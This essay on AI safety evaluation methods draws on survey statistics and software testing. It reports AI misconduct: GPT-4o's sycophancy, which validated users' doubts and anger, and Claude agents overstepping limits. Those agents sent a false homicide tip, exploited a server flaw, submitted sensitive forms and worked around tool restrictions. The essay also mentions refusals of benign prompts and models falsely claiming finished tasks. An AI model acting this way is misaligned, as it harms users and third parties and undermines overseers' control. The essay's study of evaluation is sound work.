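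The final prompts may not have been entirely benign. The grader's instructions describe each one as an ordinary request with an "adversarial modification", and the grader has to assess how far the modification influenced the model. That would make the prompts adversarial, even if they read like innocent questions. The definition of failure is also broad, since it includes verbosity, which is judged partly by length.

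Human reviewers confirmed most of the failures. In a version of the experiment with images, the automatic grader put GPT-4o's rate of risky verbose responses at 57.3%, and human reviewers put it at 52.9%. Prompts that SecLens optimised against GPT-4o also worked 40% to 46% of the time on five other models. The weakness therefore extends beyond one model, and ordinary users may sometimes trigger it by accident.

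### Agreement with the user

A model can also do harm by agreeing with someone it should contradict. The best-documented case is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. An ordinary prompt describing a grievance or a plan could bring this out.

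OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, so this signal probably favoured agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

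OpenAI checked the new model in several ways before launching it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts, covering maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

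OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not told its expert testers to look for it. Some of the testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety tests that could block a launch were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", although OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. The company went ahead with the launch because the numbers were good, despite the unease of a few testers, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

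Testing ordinary prompts is not enough if the responses are graded by measures that favour the harmful behaviour. The user trial did put ordinary prompts from real people through the model, but OpenAI judged the responses by ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that tells people what they want to hear can do well on all of these, so the trial looked like a success. User approval had also helped to cause the problem in training.

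OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong, so it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This is good evidence that monitoring after launch is valuable, since OpenAI found a fault within days that its earlier checks had missed. But a few days is a long time for a product that 500 million people use each week, the figure given in OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The post-mortem doesn't estimate how many of them received sycophantic responses.

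Afterwards OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to consider blocking a launch over behavioural problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user trial looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline tests and user trials, and let some volunteers try new models early. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle, and it promised to explain even small changes in future.

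OpenAI said it had also learned how many people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. A category that deserved little attention when evaluators last considered it can become important because users have changed what they ask, even if the model has not become worse.

### Actions beyond the request

The risks change when a model works as an agent, meaning it can use tools to browse websites, edit files or run programs. An agent may complete a harmless task as its user asked, but also take an action that nobody requested.

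In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled in and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model posed as a possible witness who had seen someone "matching the description" in the area. The page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

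The tip was marked as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police department didn't know about it until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this and similar cases into four categories. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction when it should stop.

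The tasks were ordinary. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, lists web search, scientific analysis, filling in forms and collecting data. It adds that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about the permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures, but that people give agents vague tasks every day. A refusal test would not have caught these failures, because Claude had no reason to refuse any of the tasks.

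Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier in the year. It still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour, and it began changing its training. A failure rate can't be calculated from the known cases alone, since they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong and any cases Anthropic has yet to find. The false tip shows one advantage of random selection, because an evaluator choosing web pages by hand to test for harmful behaviour might never have thought of a police tip form.

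Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, measured rates of harmful behaviour. They began with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work such as managing files and using office software. A language model proposed harms that could plausibly occur during each task. For each harm, it slightly altered the task's instruction to make that harm more likely. The altered instruction had to sound like something a user would say, leave a safe way to do the task, and not ask for the harm. This produced 361 starting points.

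An agent then carried out the altered instruction on a test computer, and other models checked what it had done. If it had done no harm, a model studied the attempt and reworded the instruction, up to ten times. The table shows how many starting points eventually led to harm when GPT-5 did the rewording.

| Agent | Tasks in the operating system | Tasks across several applications |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5% | 60.8% |
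| Operator (OpenAI) | 81.6% | 67.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 86.7% |

In one case, the user wanted an account with limited privileges, and the agent set it up by changing the login settings for the whole machine, which made every other account less secure. In others, an agent given a vague request to tidy up deleted far too much. From about one starting point in ten, Claude Haiku 4.5 did harm that the automatic grader classed as high or critical. Jones and colleagues later tried the most dangerous cases on the newer Claude Opus 4.6, and the grader still found harm in 70% to 80% of them.

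People who checked a sample of the harmful outcomes by hand agreed with the grader's full assessment 79.5% of the time. If that proportion holds for all of Haiku's operating-system tasks, its 72.5% rate falls to about 58%. The rewording had a larger effect, since only 14% to 31% of the successes came from the first altered instruction and the rest needed further attempts. Like the SecLens results, these rates show that a harmful wording is often close to a harmless one, but they don't measure how often a user would use one by accident.

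Agents did harm much less often with the original instructions, partly because of how Jones and colleagues chose them. For Haiku and Operator, they kept only the tasks in which the agent had done no harm in five runs with the original wording. This helps attribute any later harm to the new wording, but a task that goes wrong 13% of the time still has about an even chance of getting through five runs without harm, since 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50. Pooling the clean runs from all the tasks and treating them as one large successful test would also be a mistake, because the researchers had discarded every task with a failure.

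The study understates the danger to users because it excludes simple slips, such as clicking Delete when the agent meant to click Save. Jones and colleagues left these out because they expected more capable models to stop making them, but the user loses the file whether or not the agent meant to delete it.

Two other studies found that agents given harmless instructions caused harm. When Chen and colleagues applied SecLens to agents, between 35% and 58% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the task. In one, a user asked an agent to find a pair of Apple AirPods and it ordered them without asking. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which every instruction is benign and the harm becomes apparent only while the agent is working. In its comparison of two instructions derived from the same task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused the openly malicious one but carried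 out the benign one, with a harmful result. An evaluator who tested only the malicious version would have recorded a pass.

### Near-perfect scores on benign prompts

Some evidence supports the assumption that harmless requests get safe responses. Zheng, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2025), in *Behind the Mask*, tested three small open models on 400 camouflaged jailbreaks, which disguise a dangerous aim as an engineering problem, and on 100 benign prompts. GPT-4o graded the responses on several scales from 0 to 20, where higher is safer. On the scale for harmful potential, the models averaged between 8.86 and 9.21 on the camouflaged prompts and between 19.94 and 19.96 on the benign ones.

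Mistral-7B had the lowest average score on the benign prompts, 19.94. Assuming one response to each prompt, its 100 responses lost only about six points in total, so even a response that lost all six would have scored about 14. By GPT-4o's scoring, then, none of the three models gave a seriously dangerous response to any of the benign prompts. The models complied fully with 94% of the camouflaged jailbreaks, so an evaluator looking for faults to fix in these models would learn more from those prompts than from the benign ones.

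But with 100 benign prompts, the test could reliably detect only fairly common failures. The formula for repeated attempts at a single request also gives the chance of seeing at least one failure here, with k = 100.

| True failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 prompts |
|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The test would probably have detected a model that gave dangerous answers to 3% of benign requests, but it would probably have missed one that did so once in 1,000 requests. At that lower rate, a service handling a million requests a day would still give a thousand dangerous answers daily. All three models answered the same 100 prompts, so the sample for each model is 100, not 300.

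The choice of prompts matters as well as their number. Zheng and colleagues included the benign prompts mainly to check that their grading system gave high scores to safe responses, and they acknowledge that these prompts were simpler than the harmful ones. One asked for a short story about a friendly robot who helps a gardener, which gives a model little opportunity to offer dangerous advice. GPT-4o gave a response to this prompt full marks for harmful potential, but only 8 out of 20 for safety awareness and 5 for safeguards, because GPT-4o had applied engineering standards to fiction. Each test was also a single exchange of text, so the models had no tools to misuse and no long conversation in which to reinforce a user's false beliefs.

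## What an unsampled category does to a failure-rate estimate

A clean result on 100 benign prompts at least rules out a model that often gives dangerous answers to such requests, which a test with no benign prompts can't do. Any overall failure rate reported from such a test therefore includes a guess about the benign requests, and counting them as safe means assuming their failure rate is zero. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they leave parts of a population out of their samples to save money, and they have worked out how large the resulting error is and when it is tolerable.

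### Adding up the strata

In stratified sampling, an evaluator divides a population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Here the population is all the prompts that users send to a model over some period. Stratum h has a share of the traffic, W_h, and a failure rate, p_h. The overall failure rate is

p = Σ W_h p_h.

For example, if 10% of prompts are about health and the model fails on 1% of those, health adds 0.1 percentage points to the total. Nobody knows the true p_h, so the evaluator tests n_h prompts from each stratum, counts k_h failures and calculates

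p̂ = Σ W_h k_h / n_h.

This estimate is right on average as long as every stratum gets some test prompts, no matter how the evaluator divides them. A small stratum can supply half of the prompts without distorting the result, because multiplying by W_h reduces its contribution to the proper size. A developer can estimate the traffic shares from its own logs. Outsiders usually can't, so they can't combine the scores in a system card into an overall rate, even if the test prompts were random samples of their categories.

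If stratum 0 gets no prompts, then k_0/n_0 is 0/0, which has no value, and the evaluator has to supply a number. Entering zero makes the estimate too low, on average, by

W_0 p_0.

This expression does not include sample size, so the missing amount is the same after a thousand prompts as after a million. Testing more prompts in the other strata only makes the estimate for those strata more precise. Statisticians call this kind of systematic error bias, to distinguish it from sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

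The evaluator could also publish the failure rate of the tested stratum alone. That figure is correct for the stratum, but a reader who takes it for the overall rate will be wrong by W_0(p_1 − p_0), where p_1 is the rate in the tested stratum. If the tested prompts are harder than the rest, this reader will overestimate the model's failure rate. OpenAI guards against that mistake by warning that its error rates do not represent average traffic, but the warning doesn't include the average rate.

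### An invented example

Suppose contested prompts make up 2% of a model's traffic and the evaluator tests only those. The figures in this table are invented.

| Prompts | Share of traffic | Failure rate, old model | Failure rate, new model | Failures per million prompts, old model | Failures per million prompts, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contested | 2% | 5% | 2.5% | 1,000 | 500 |
| All others | 98% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1,960 | 3,920 |
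| Total | 100% | 0.296% | 0.442% | 2,960 | 4,420 |

The old model fails 25 times as often on a contested prompt as on any other, but about two thirds of its failures come from the other prompts because there are 49 times as many of them. An evaluator who enters a failure rate of zero for those prompts will estimate the overall rate at about 0.1%, a third of the true rate. The 95% confidence interval around that estimate is roughly 0.091% to 0.109% with 10,000 contested prompts, and 0.099% to 0.101% with a million. The true rate is far outside both intervals, because testing more contested prompts reduces the sampling error but not the error from entering zero for the rest.

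The new model halves the failure rate on contested prompts and doubles it on the rest. Because the test covers only contested prompts, it shows a 50% improvement, although the total number of failures rises by 49%. Even a rise from one in 500 to one in 400 in the failure rate on the other prompts would have offset the improvement, leaving the total number of failures about the same.

These totals treat all failures as equally bad, but some do more harm than others. If a failure on a contested prompt does ten times as much harm as one elsewhere, the new model reduces total harm by about 25%, and releasing it is the right decision even though the test overstated the benefit. If it does about four times as much harm, the two models are equally harmful. Many successors will improve on both kinds of prompt, in which case the test correctly shows an improvement. The score on contested prompts looks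 the same in all of these cases, so an evaluator can't use it to tell which one applies.

### Cut-off sampling

In cut-off sampling, survey designers deliberately give some units no chance of selection. A typical reason is that these units contribute little to the total and cost a lot to include (Haziza, Chauvet and Deville, 2008, *A Note on Sampling and Estimation in the Presence of Cut-Off Sampling*).

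Business surveys often meet both conditions, since a few large firms account for most of an industry's output. Benedetti, Bee and Espa (2010), in *A Framework for Cut-off Sampling in Business Survey Design*, describe a common design with three strata. The statistical office surveys every firm in the "take-all" stratum, samples the "take-some" stratum and ignores the "take-nothing" stratum. They cite Statistics Canada's monthly survey of manufacturing, which left out the establishments responsible for the bottom 2% of shipments in each province.

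Benedetti and colleagues judge such a design by its mean squared error, which is the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias. Excluding a stratum is worthwhile if it reduces variance by more than it adds in squared bias, which can happen when the budget is very small. In the invented example, an evaluator who can test only 500 prompts should expect a smaller squared error from testing contested prompts alone, and assuming zero failures in the rest, than from testing a random sample of all traffic. The random sample would contain only one or two failures on average, so its estimate would depend heavily on chance.

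With a larger budget, the comparison reverses. *Comments on "Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples"* (2022) uses mean squared error to show how small the effective size of a very large data set can be when its selection is defective. By this measure, even an unlimited number of contested prompts in the example would estimate the old model's overall failure rate no more accurately than a random sample of about 770 prompts. But the evaluator can't calculate that figure without knowing the failure rate in the excluded category.

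Statistical offices avoid that difficulty by using older data. The US Office of Management and Budget's 2006 standards for federal surveys explain that designers usually rank units by a key variable, often the quantity of interest from an earlier period. A 90% cut-off sample consists of the largest units that together account for at least 90% of the total. *Determination of the threshold in cutoff sampling using response burden* also describes offices setting the threshold to capture a minimum share of the total.

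The contested prompts in the example account for only 34% of the old model's failures. For that share to reach 90%, the model would have to fail on no more than one in 8,800 of the other prompts, and to match the 98% in the Canadian survey, no more than one in 48,000. The Canadian survey also excludes the smallest units, whereas an evaluator who skips ordinary prompts excludes most of the traffic. A workshop with five employees is too small to produce a tenth of a province's output, but the skipped prompts make up 98% of traffic, so a slight rise in their failure rate adds thousands of failures.

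Older data can also supply a correction. Benedetti and colleagues multiply the total for the included units by 1 + δ̃, where δ̃ is the ratio of the excluded total to the included total at the last census. If the true ratio is now δ, the bias is

(δ̃ − δ) × (total for the included units).

Suppose the evaluator tested every category once, on the old model, and found that the ratio of failures outside the contested test to failures inside it was 0.196/0.1 = 1.96. The new model's contested failures amount to 0.05% of traffic, so the corrected estimate of its overall rate is 0.05% × 2.96, or about 0.15%. The true rate is 0.442%, but the corrected estimate still suggests that failures have halved. The correction works only if failures inside and outside the test change in proportion. OpenAI relies on the same assumption when it divides its bias score on hard prompts by ten.

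Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on what connects the two groups. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, discusses it in a handbook on data quality. Some price surveys use no random sample, so their results depend on prices outside the sample changing in much the same way as those inside it. Competition makes this somewhat plausible because it pushes shops selling similar products towards similar price changes. The nearest equivalent for a language model is that all its responses come from the same training. OpenAI's results suggest that this connection is weak, since GPT-5.5 Instant did much worse than its predecessor on gore but slightly better on nonviolent illicit behaviour. Guadarrama, Molina and Tillé (2020) warn in *Small area estimation methods under cut-off sampling* that simple estimates may be "severely biased" if the excluded units differ from the sampled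 ones.

For these reasons OMB does not let federal agencies use a cut-off sample merely because it is convenient. They must justify it statistically and be able to measure the error in the resulting estimates. OMB's guidelines also ask them to document:

- what other designs they considered and why they chose this one
- how large the bias might be
- how they will measure the error
- that they excluded units impartially, on objective grounds

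These rules don't bind AI companies, but they are a useful guide to what a company could include when it announces that it has retired a test. Saturation, OpenAI's reason for retiring its standard disallowed-content set, is the kind of objective reason OMB has in mind. Estimating the possible bias would also require the share of traffic made up of the kinds of requests in that set, and the highest failure rate on them that the company considers plausible for its next model.

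An evaluator can also avoid the bias by limiting the claim to the categories sampled. Eurostat notes that a survey with a cut-off may define its target population as businesses with more than a certain number of employees, even though many users want to know about all businesses. The estimate is then sound, but only for businesses above the cut-off. Similarly, "The model fails on 5% of contested prompts" is a sound statement, but it doesn't give the failure rate across all prompts.

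Benedetti and colleagues complain that business surveys use cut-offs so routinely that the practice has become "uncritical", and that designers mostly ignore its effect on their conclusions.

### Neyman allocation

An evaluator who includes every stratum still has to decide how many prompts to give each one. The standard rule comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*. Historians have argued over who was first with some of the results in sampling theory, but Fienberg and Tanur (1995) credit this paper with a pivotal role in turning the mathematics into practical plans for large surveys. People in other fields still occasionally rediscover the rule, according to *Neyman Allocation, only exact* (2020).

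The variance of the stratified estimate is

Σ W_h² S_h² / n_h,

where S_h is the standard deviation within stratum h, a measure of how much the outcome varies from prompt to prompt. For a test that the model either passes or fails, S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)). This is largest when the model fails half the time, and it is zero when the model always passes or always fails.

One more prompt in stratum h reduces the variance by about W_h²S_h²/n_h². If this gain is bigger in one stratum than in another, the evaluator can improve the estimate by moving a prompt to where the gain is bigger. Nothing is left to improve once the gains are equal, which happens when

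n_h is proportional to W_h S_h.

This is the best statistical argument for concentrating on the categories where a model's behaviour is uncertain. When almost every response in a stratum passes, the results vary little, so the stratum needs fewer prompts for its size. In the example, the standard deviation S is about 0.218 for contested prompts and 0.045 for the others, so Neyman's rule sets the sampling rate for contested prompts at nearly five times the rate for the rest.

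Even so, the rule assigns about 91% of the test prompts to the settled category, because that category's size outweighs its uniformity. Out of 10,000 test prompts, about 900 would be contested and 9,100 settled. The table compares this split with two other ways of dividing 10,000 prompts when testing the old model, whose true failure rate is 0.296%.

| Allocation | Contested prompts | Other prompts | Standard error of the overall failure rate |
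|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman | 905 | 9,095 | 0.048 points |
| In proportion to traffic | 200 | 9,800 | 0.054 points |
| Mostly contested | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.139 points |

Neyman's rule is only slightly better than dividing the prompts in proportion to traffic. Giving nine tenths of the budget to contested prompts nearly triples the standard error, but the estimate is still right on average because the sample includes prompts from both strata.

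The split changes if some failures do more harm than others. An evaluator estimating total harm multiplies each S_h by the harm a failure in that stratum does. If a contested failure is ten times as harmful as any other, each stratum gets about half of the prompts. At 90 times as harmful, contested prompts get nine tenths, and at 1,000 times they get 99%, which still leaves the settled category about 100 prompts out of 10,000. For requests about biological weapons, a factor of 1,000 may well be too low, so the rule can support a test made up almost entirely of such requests.

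Accounting for testing costs usually reduces the contested share of the sample. If prompts in one stratum cost more to test, the evaluator divides that stratum's share by the square root of the cost per prompt. Contested prompts are the most likely to need a human grader, because people disagree about the right response. If each costs nine times as much as an ordinary prompt, and all failures are equally harmful, the contested share of the sample drops from 9% to about 3%.

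All of this applies only if the evaluator wants to estimate an overall failure rate. Someone who just wants to know which of two models is better on contested prompts should test only those prompts.

### When the assumed failure rate is zero

The evaluator needs S_h to plan a test with Neyman's rule, but S_h depends on the failure rate that the test is supposed to measure. Survey designers therefore estimate S_h from earlier data or make an informed guess. In *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, Kadane recalls that it "was not too hard to guess" the variances of the strata when planning an audit of a government database.

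A rough guess at the settled category's failure rate is usually good enough. The table shows how the category's share of the test prompts depends on the rate the evaluator assumes. Contested prompts still fail 5% of the time, and all failures count equally.

| Assumed failure rate in the settled category | Share of test prompts it receives |
|---|---|
| 1 in 500 (the true rate) | 91% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 76% |
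| 1 in 50,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 24% |
| Zero | 0% |

An evaluator who underestimates the settled category's failure rate a hundredfold still gives that category half of the prompts. With a budget of 10,000, those 5,000 or so prompts should produce around ten failures where the evaluator expected none. The evaluator will notice the discrepancy and correct the assumed rate before the next test.

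An assumed failure rate of exactly zero never gets corrected in this way. It makes S_h zero, so the formula assigns the category no prompts and the test produces no evidence against the assumption. The evaluator can repeat this with every new model and see nothing wrong. Believing that a category is very safe therefore has quite different consequences from treating it as perfectly safe.

A small pilot test doesn't reliably solve the problem. If the true failure rate is one in 500, 100 pilot prompts have an 82% chance of producing no failures. An evaluator who puts the observed rate of zero into the formula will drop the category, this time with data that seem to support the decision. The evaluator should enter a small positive rate consistent with the pilot results, or set a minimum number of prompts for every category.

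### The debate over partition testing

Software engineers argued about a similar question in the 1980s and 1990s. In partition testing, a tester divides a program's possible inputs into classes and tries one or a few from each, assuming that the program treats all the inputs in a class alike. In random testing, the tester ignores the classes and draws inputs from the whole range.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, call a class of inputs homogeneous if the program succeeds on all of them or fails on all of them. They prove that if every class groups inputs with the same required output and the same actual output, then passing one test per class shows that the program is correct. But to establish that the classes have this property, a tester must work out what the program does with every input, which already amounts to a proof of correctness. In practice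 classes are mixed, and the single test may pass while other inputs in the same class fail. Someone can always say afterwards that the tester should have divided the class more finely.

Presuming a category safe after a few passes also assumes that the model handles every prompt in it alike. That assumption can fail, as it did when Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused benign requests that had a long preamble. Even for a single prompt, a language model's response varies from run to run.

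Simulations by Duran and Ntafos in 1984 found that partition testing had only a small advantage over random testing. Most testers had expected a clear advantage, because partition testing uses what they know about the program. In one case, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 tests spread over 25 classes. Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of classes, their failure rates and their homogeneity, and in this model random testing was always at least 80% as likely as partition testing to find a failure.

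They then tried a model with one exposed class and 24 "hidden" classes that random inputs seldom reached. When each hidden class had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input, and the overall failure rate was low, partition testing was clearly better. When that chance fell to 0.1%, random testing was significantly better. Hamlet and Taylor concluded that dividing up the inputs helps only if it directs more tests to places where failures are likely. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that has failed before, that an inexperienced programmer wrote or that makes its designer uneasy. Evaluators who collect difficult prompts do much the same thing, and these results support that approach when the aim is to find faults.

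Hamlet and Taylor distinguish testing to find faults from testing to gain confidence that a program will work in daily use. The second requires inputs that resemble daily use, not strange inputs chosen to cause trouble. If a program passes a test with one input from each of 100 classes, the tester can have high confidence only that it fails less than about one time in 25. Tests aimed at known faults also lose their value once programmers have fixed those faults, because passing them is then little evidence of anything else. Hamlet and Taylor considered a release test assembled from old debugging tests "particularly untrustworthy".

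*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), from Bell Labs, rejects as incorrect some of the earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing. Mathematical work in the 1990s had shown that whether partition testing does better than random testing depends on how the tester allocates the tests. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, found that partition testing can be much better or much worse than random testing. It is never worse if all the classes are the same size and get the same number of tests.

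Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, extended this to classes of different sizes. Partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if each class gets tests in proportion to its size. The proof is short when size means share of traffic. With n tests, the chance of finding no failure is

[Π (1 − p_h)^W_h]^n with proportional allocation, and [Σ W_h(1 − p_h)]^n with random testing.

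The first bracket contains a weighted geometric mean and the second a weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean. In 2000 Chen and Yu proved that no other allocation has this guarantee. If a tester gives some class less than its share, random testing will do better when all the failures are in that class and are rare enough there.

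The table uses an invented example to show how useful the guarantee is. It gives the chance that 100 tests find at least one failure, both for the old model and for a model that never fails on contested prompts but fails on 0.4% of the others.

| How the evaluator chooses 100 prompts | Old model | Model with no contested failures |
|---|---|---|
| All contested | 99.4% | 0% |
| At random from all traffic | 25.7% | 32.5% |
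| 2 contested and 98 others | 25.8% | 32.5% |

Concentrating tests on contested prompts is by far the best way to find a failure in the old model, but it can't find one in the other model. Proportional allocation is hardly better than random testing here, though it never does worse.

In *Proportional sampling strategy*, Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) answer critics of the method, including Ntafos (1998), who objected that exact proportions can require a huge number of tests and that the method forces partition testing to imitate random testing, which is weaker. Chen, Tse and Yu reply that approximate proportions are enough and that they never called the method the best available. They recommend it to testers who don't know where the failures are, and accept that testers with good information about this should use that information. Evaluators have such information about contested prompts, so they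 have good reason to depart from proportional allocation.

For testers who can't match the proportions exactly, Chen, Tse and Yu describe a procedure that starts with one test in every class and then keeps adding tests to the class with the lowest sampling rate. They generalize this into the advice to "look for subdomains that have been relatively ignored and test them more thoroughly."

Tsoukalas and colleagues showed in 1993 how to allocate tests without the circularity in Neyman's rule. Their rule allocates tests to each category in proportion to the harm a failure there would cause, multiplied by the probability that an input belongs to that category. When the tests find no failures, this allocation gives the lowest upper limit on the expected harm. If a contested failure is ten times as harmful as any other, the settled category in the example gets 83% of the tests, compared with half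 under Neyman's rule, because a clean test offers no evidence that one category fails less often than another. The rule uses traffic and harm but no failure rates, so an evaluator who assumes that a category never fails still has to test it.

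## Difficult prompts compared with a random sample of real traffic

A developer with millions of users can draw representative samples from its logs of past conversations. In June 2026 OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which used such a sample to forecast how often OpenAI's models would fail after release and compared the forecasts with others based on difficult prompts. The method, called deployment simulation, did better than difficult prompts where a model's behaviour had changed substantially, but some of its errors were large, and a much simpler forecast did about as well overall.

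### Replaying old conversations with a new model

To forecast the behaviour of a new model X, the researchers start with conversations that users had with the current model, Y.

1. They draw user messages at random from recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard everything after it, including Y's reply.
2. Model X writes a new reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued.
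4. A grader checks every reply for each known kind of failure, using instructions that the researchers then leave unchanged. The share of replies that fail is the forecast prevalence.
5. After release, the same grader checks X's replies to real users, and the researchers compare the result with the forecast.

For example, if someone had asked GPT-5.2 to explain a tenancy agreement, the researchers would delete the explanation and have GPT-5.4 write another. The method covers only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

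Drawing messages at random gives each subject roughly its share of the test, as proportional allocation does, but evaluators don't have to list the subjects first or decide which inputs are safe. Someone still has to decide what the graders count as a failure. One grader looks for "fabricated facts", but only where the model's private reasoning indicates that a statement is untrue. Dangerous advice would pass this grader if nothing in the reasoning suggested that it was wrong.

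The sample was also limited to ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. The results provide little evidence about failures in the excluded traffic.

### The competing forecasts

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. All were "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering. Of the 20 categories the researchers tracked, eleven were disallowed content, such as hate or sexual material, and most of the others were forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

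They compared the simulation with two other forecasts. The first used the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI's sets of difficult prompts from real conversations. To predict the direction of a change, the researchers compared the old and new models' scores. To predict a rate, they fitted a line for each category,

log(prevalence) = α × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β,

using the three earlier models. Three points are a fragile basis for a line, but OpenAI had no more. This forecast was available for only nine categories, all of them disallowed content.

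The second forecast was that each failure would be as common with the new model as with the last one.

The researchers preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, publicly filing them with the tests they would use to judge them. They filed the first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before they looked at the real failure rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

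### Which failures would become more common

There were 27 changes in prevalence to predict, one for each of nine categories in each of three new models. In 13 of these, prevalence rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes, and the difficult prompts correctly predicted seven.

Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions were about extremism. All four models passed every extremism prompt, so the scores indicated no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. In real use, the rate of extremist content went from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1, 0.8 with GPT-5.2 and 4.6 with GPT-5.4. These rates are based on few failures (2.0 per 100,000 is only four in 200,000 replies), so the exact size of each change is uncertain.

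Without extremism, the simulation's lead shrinks to nine correct cases out of ten, against seven for the difficult prompts. Even with extremism included, the evidence is limited. The simulation alone was right in five of the 13 cases, and the difficult prompts alone were right in none. If the two methods were equally good, a split that one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Both methods missed a rise in sexual content with GPT-5.2, from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. In the 14 cases where prevalence changed less, neither method did much better than chance. The difficult prompts were right nine times and the simulation eight times.

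### How common they would be

The table gives the forecasts for GPT-5.4 in the nine categories where all three methods were available. The last four columns show failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Failed on difficult prompts | Forecast from difficult prompts | Forecast from simulation | Same as GPT-5.2 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
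| Harassment | 21.0% | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 2.9% | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Gore | 16.9% | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.0% | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 3.7 |

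The simulation estimated prevalence more accurately than the difficult prompts in six of the nine categories. The difficult prompts were least accurate where GPT-5.4 had a perfect score. The model passed every difficult prompt about nonviolent illicit behaviour, so the fitted line put the prevalence at 0.7 per 100,000, when it was really 11.4. A small test can't distinguish between such low rates.

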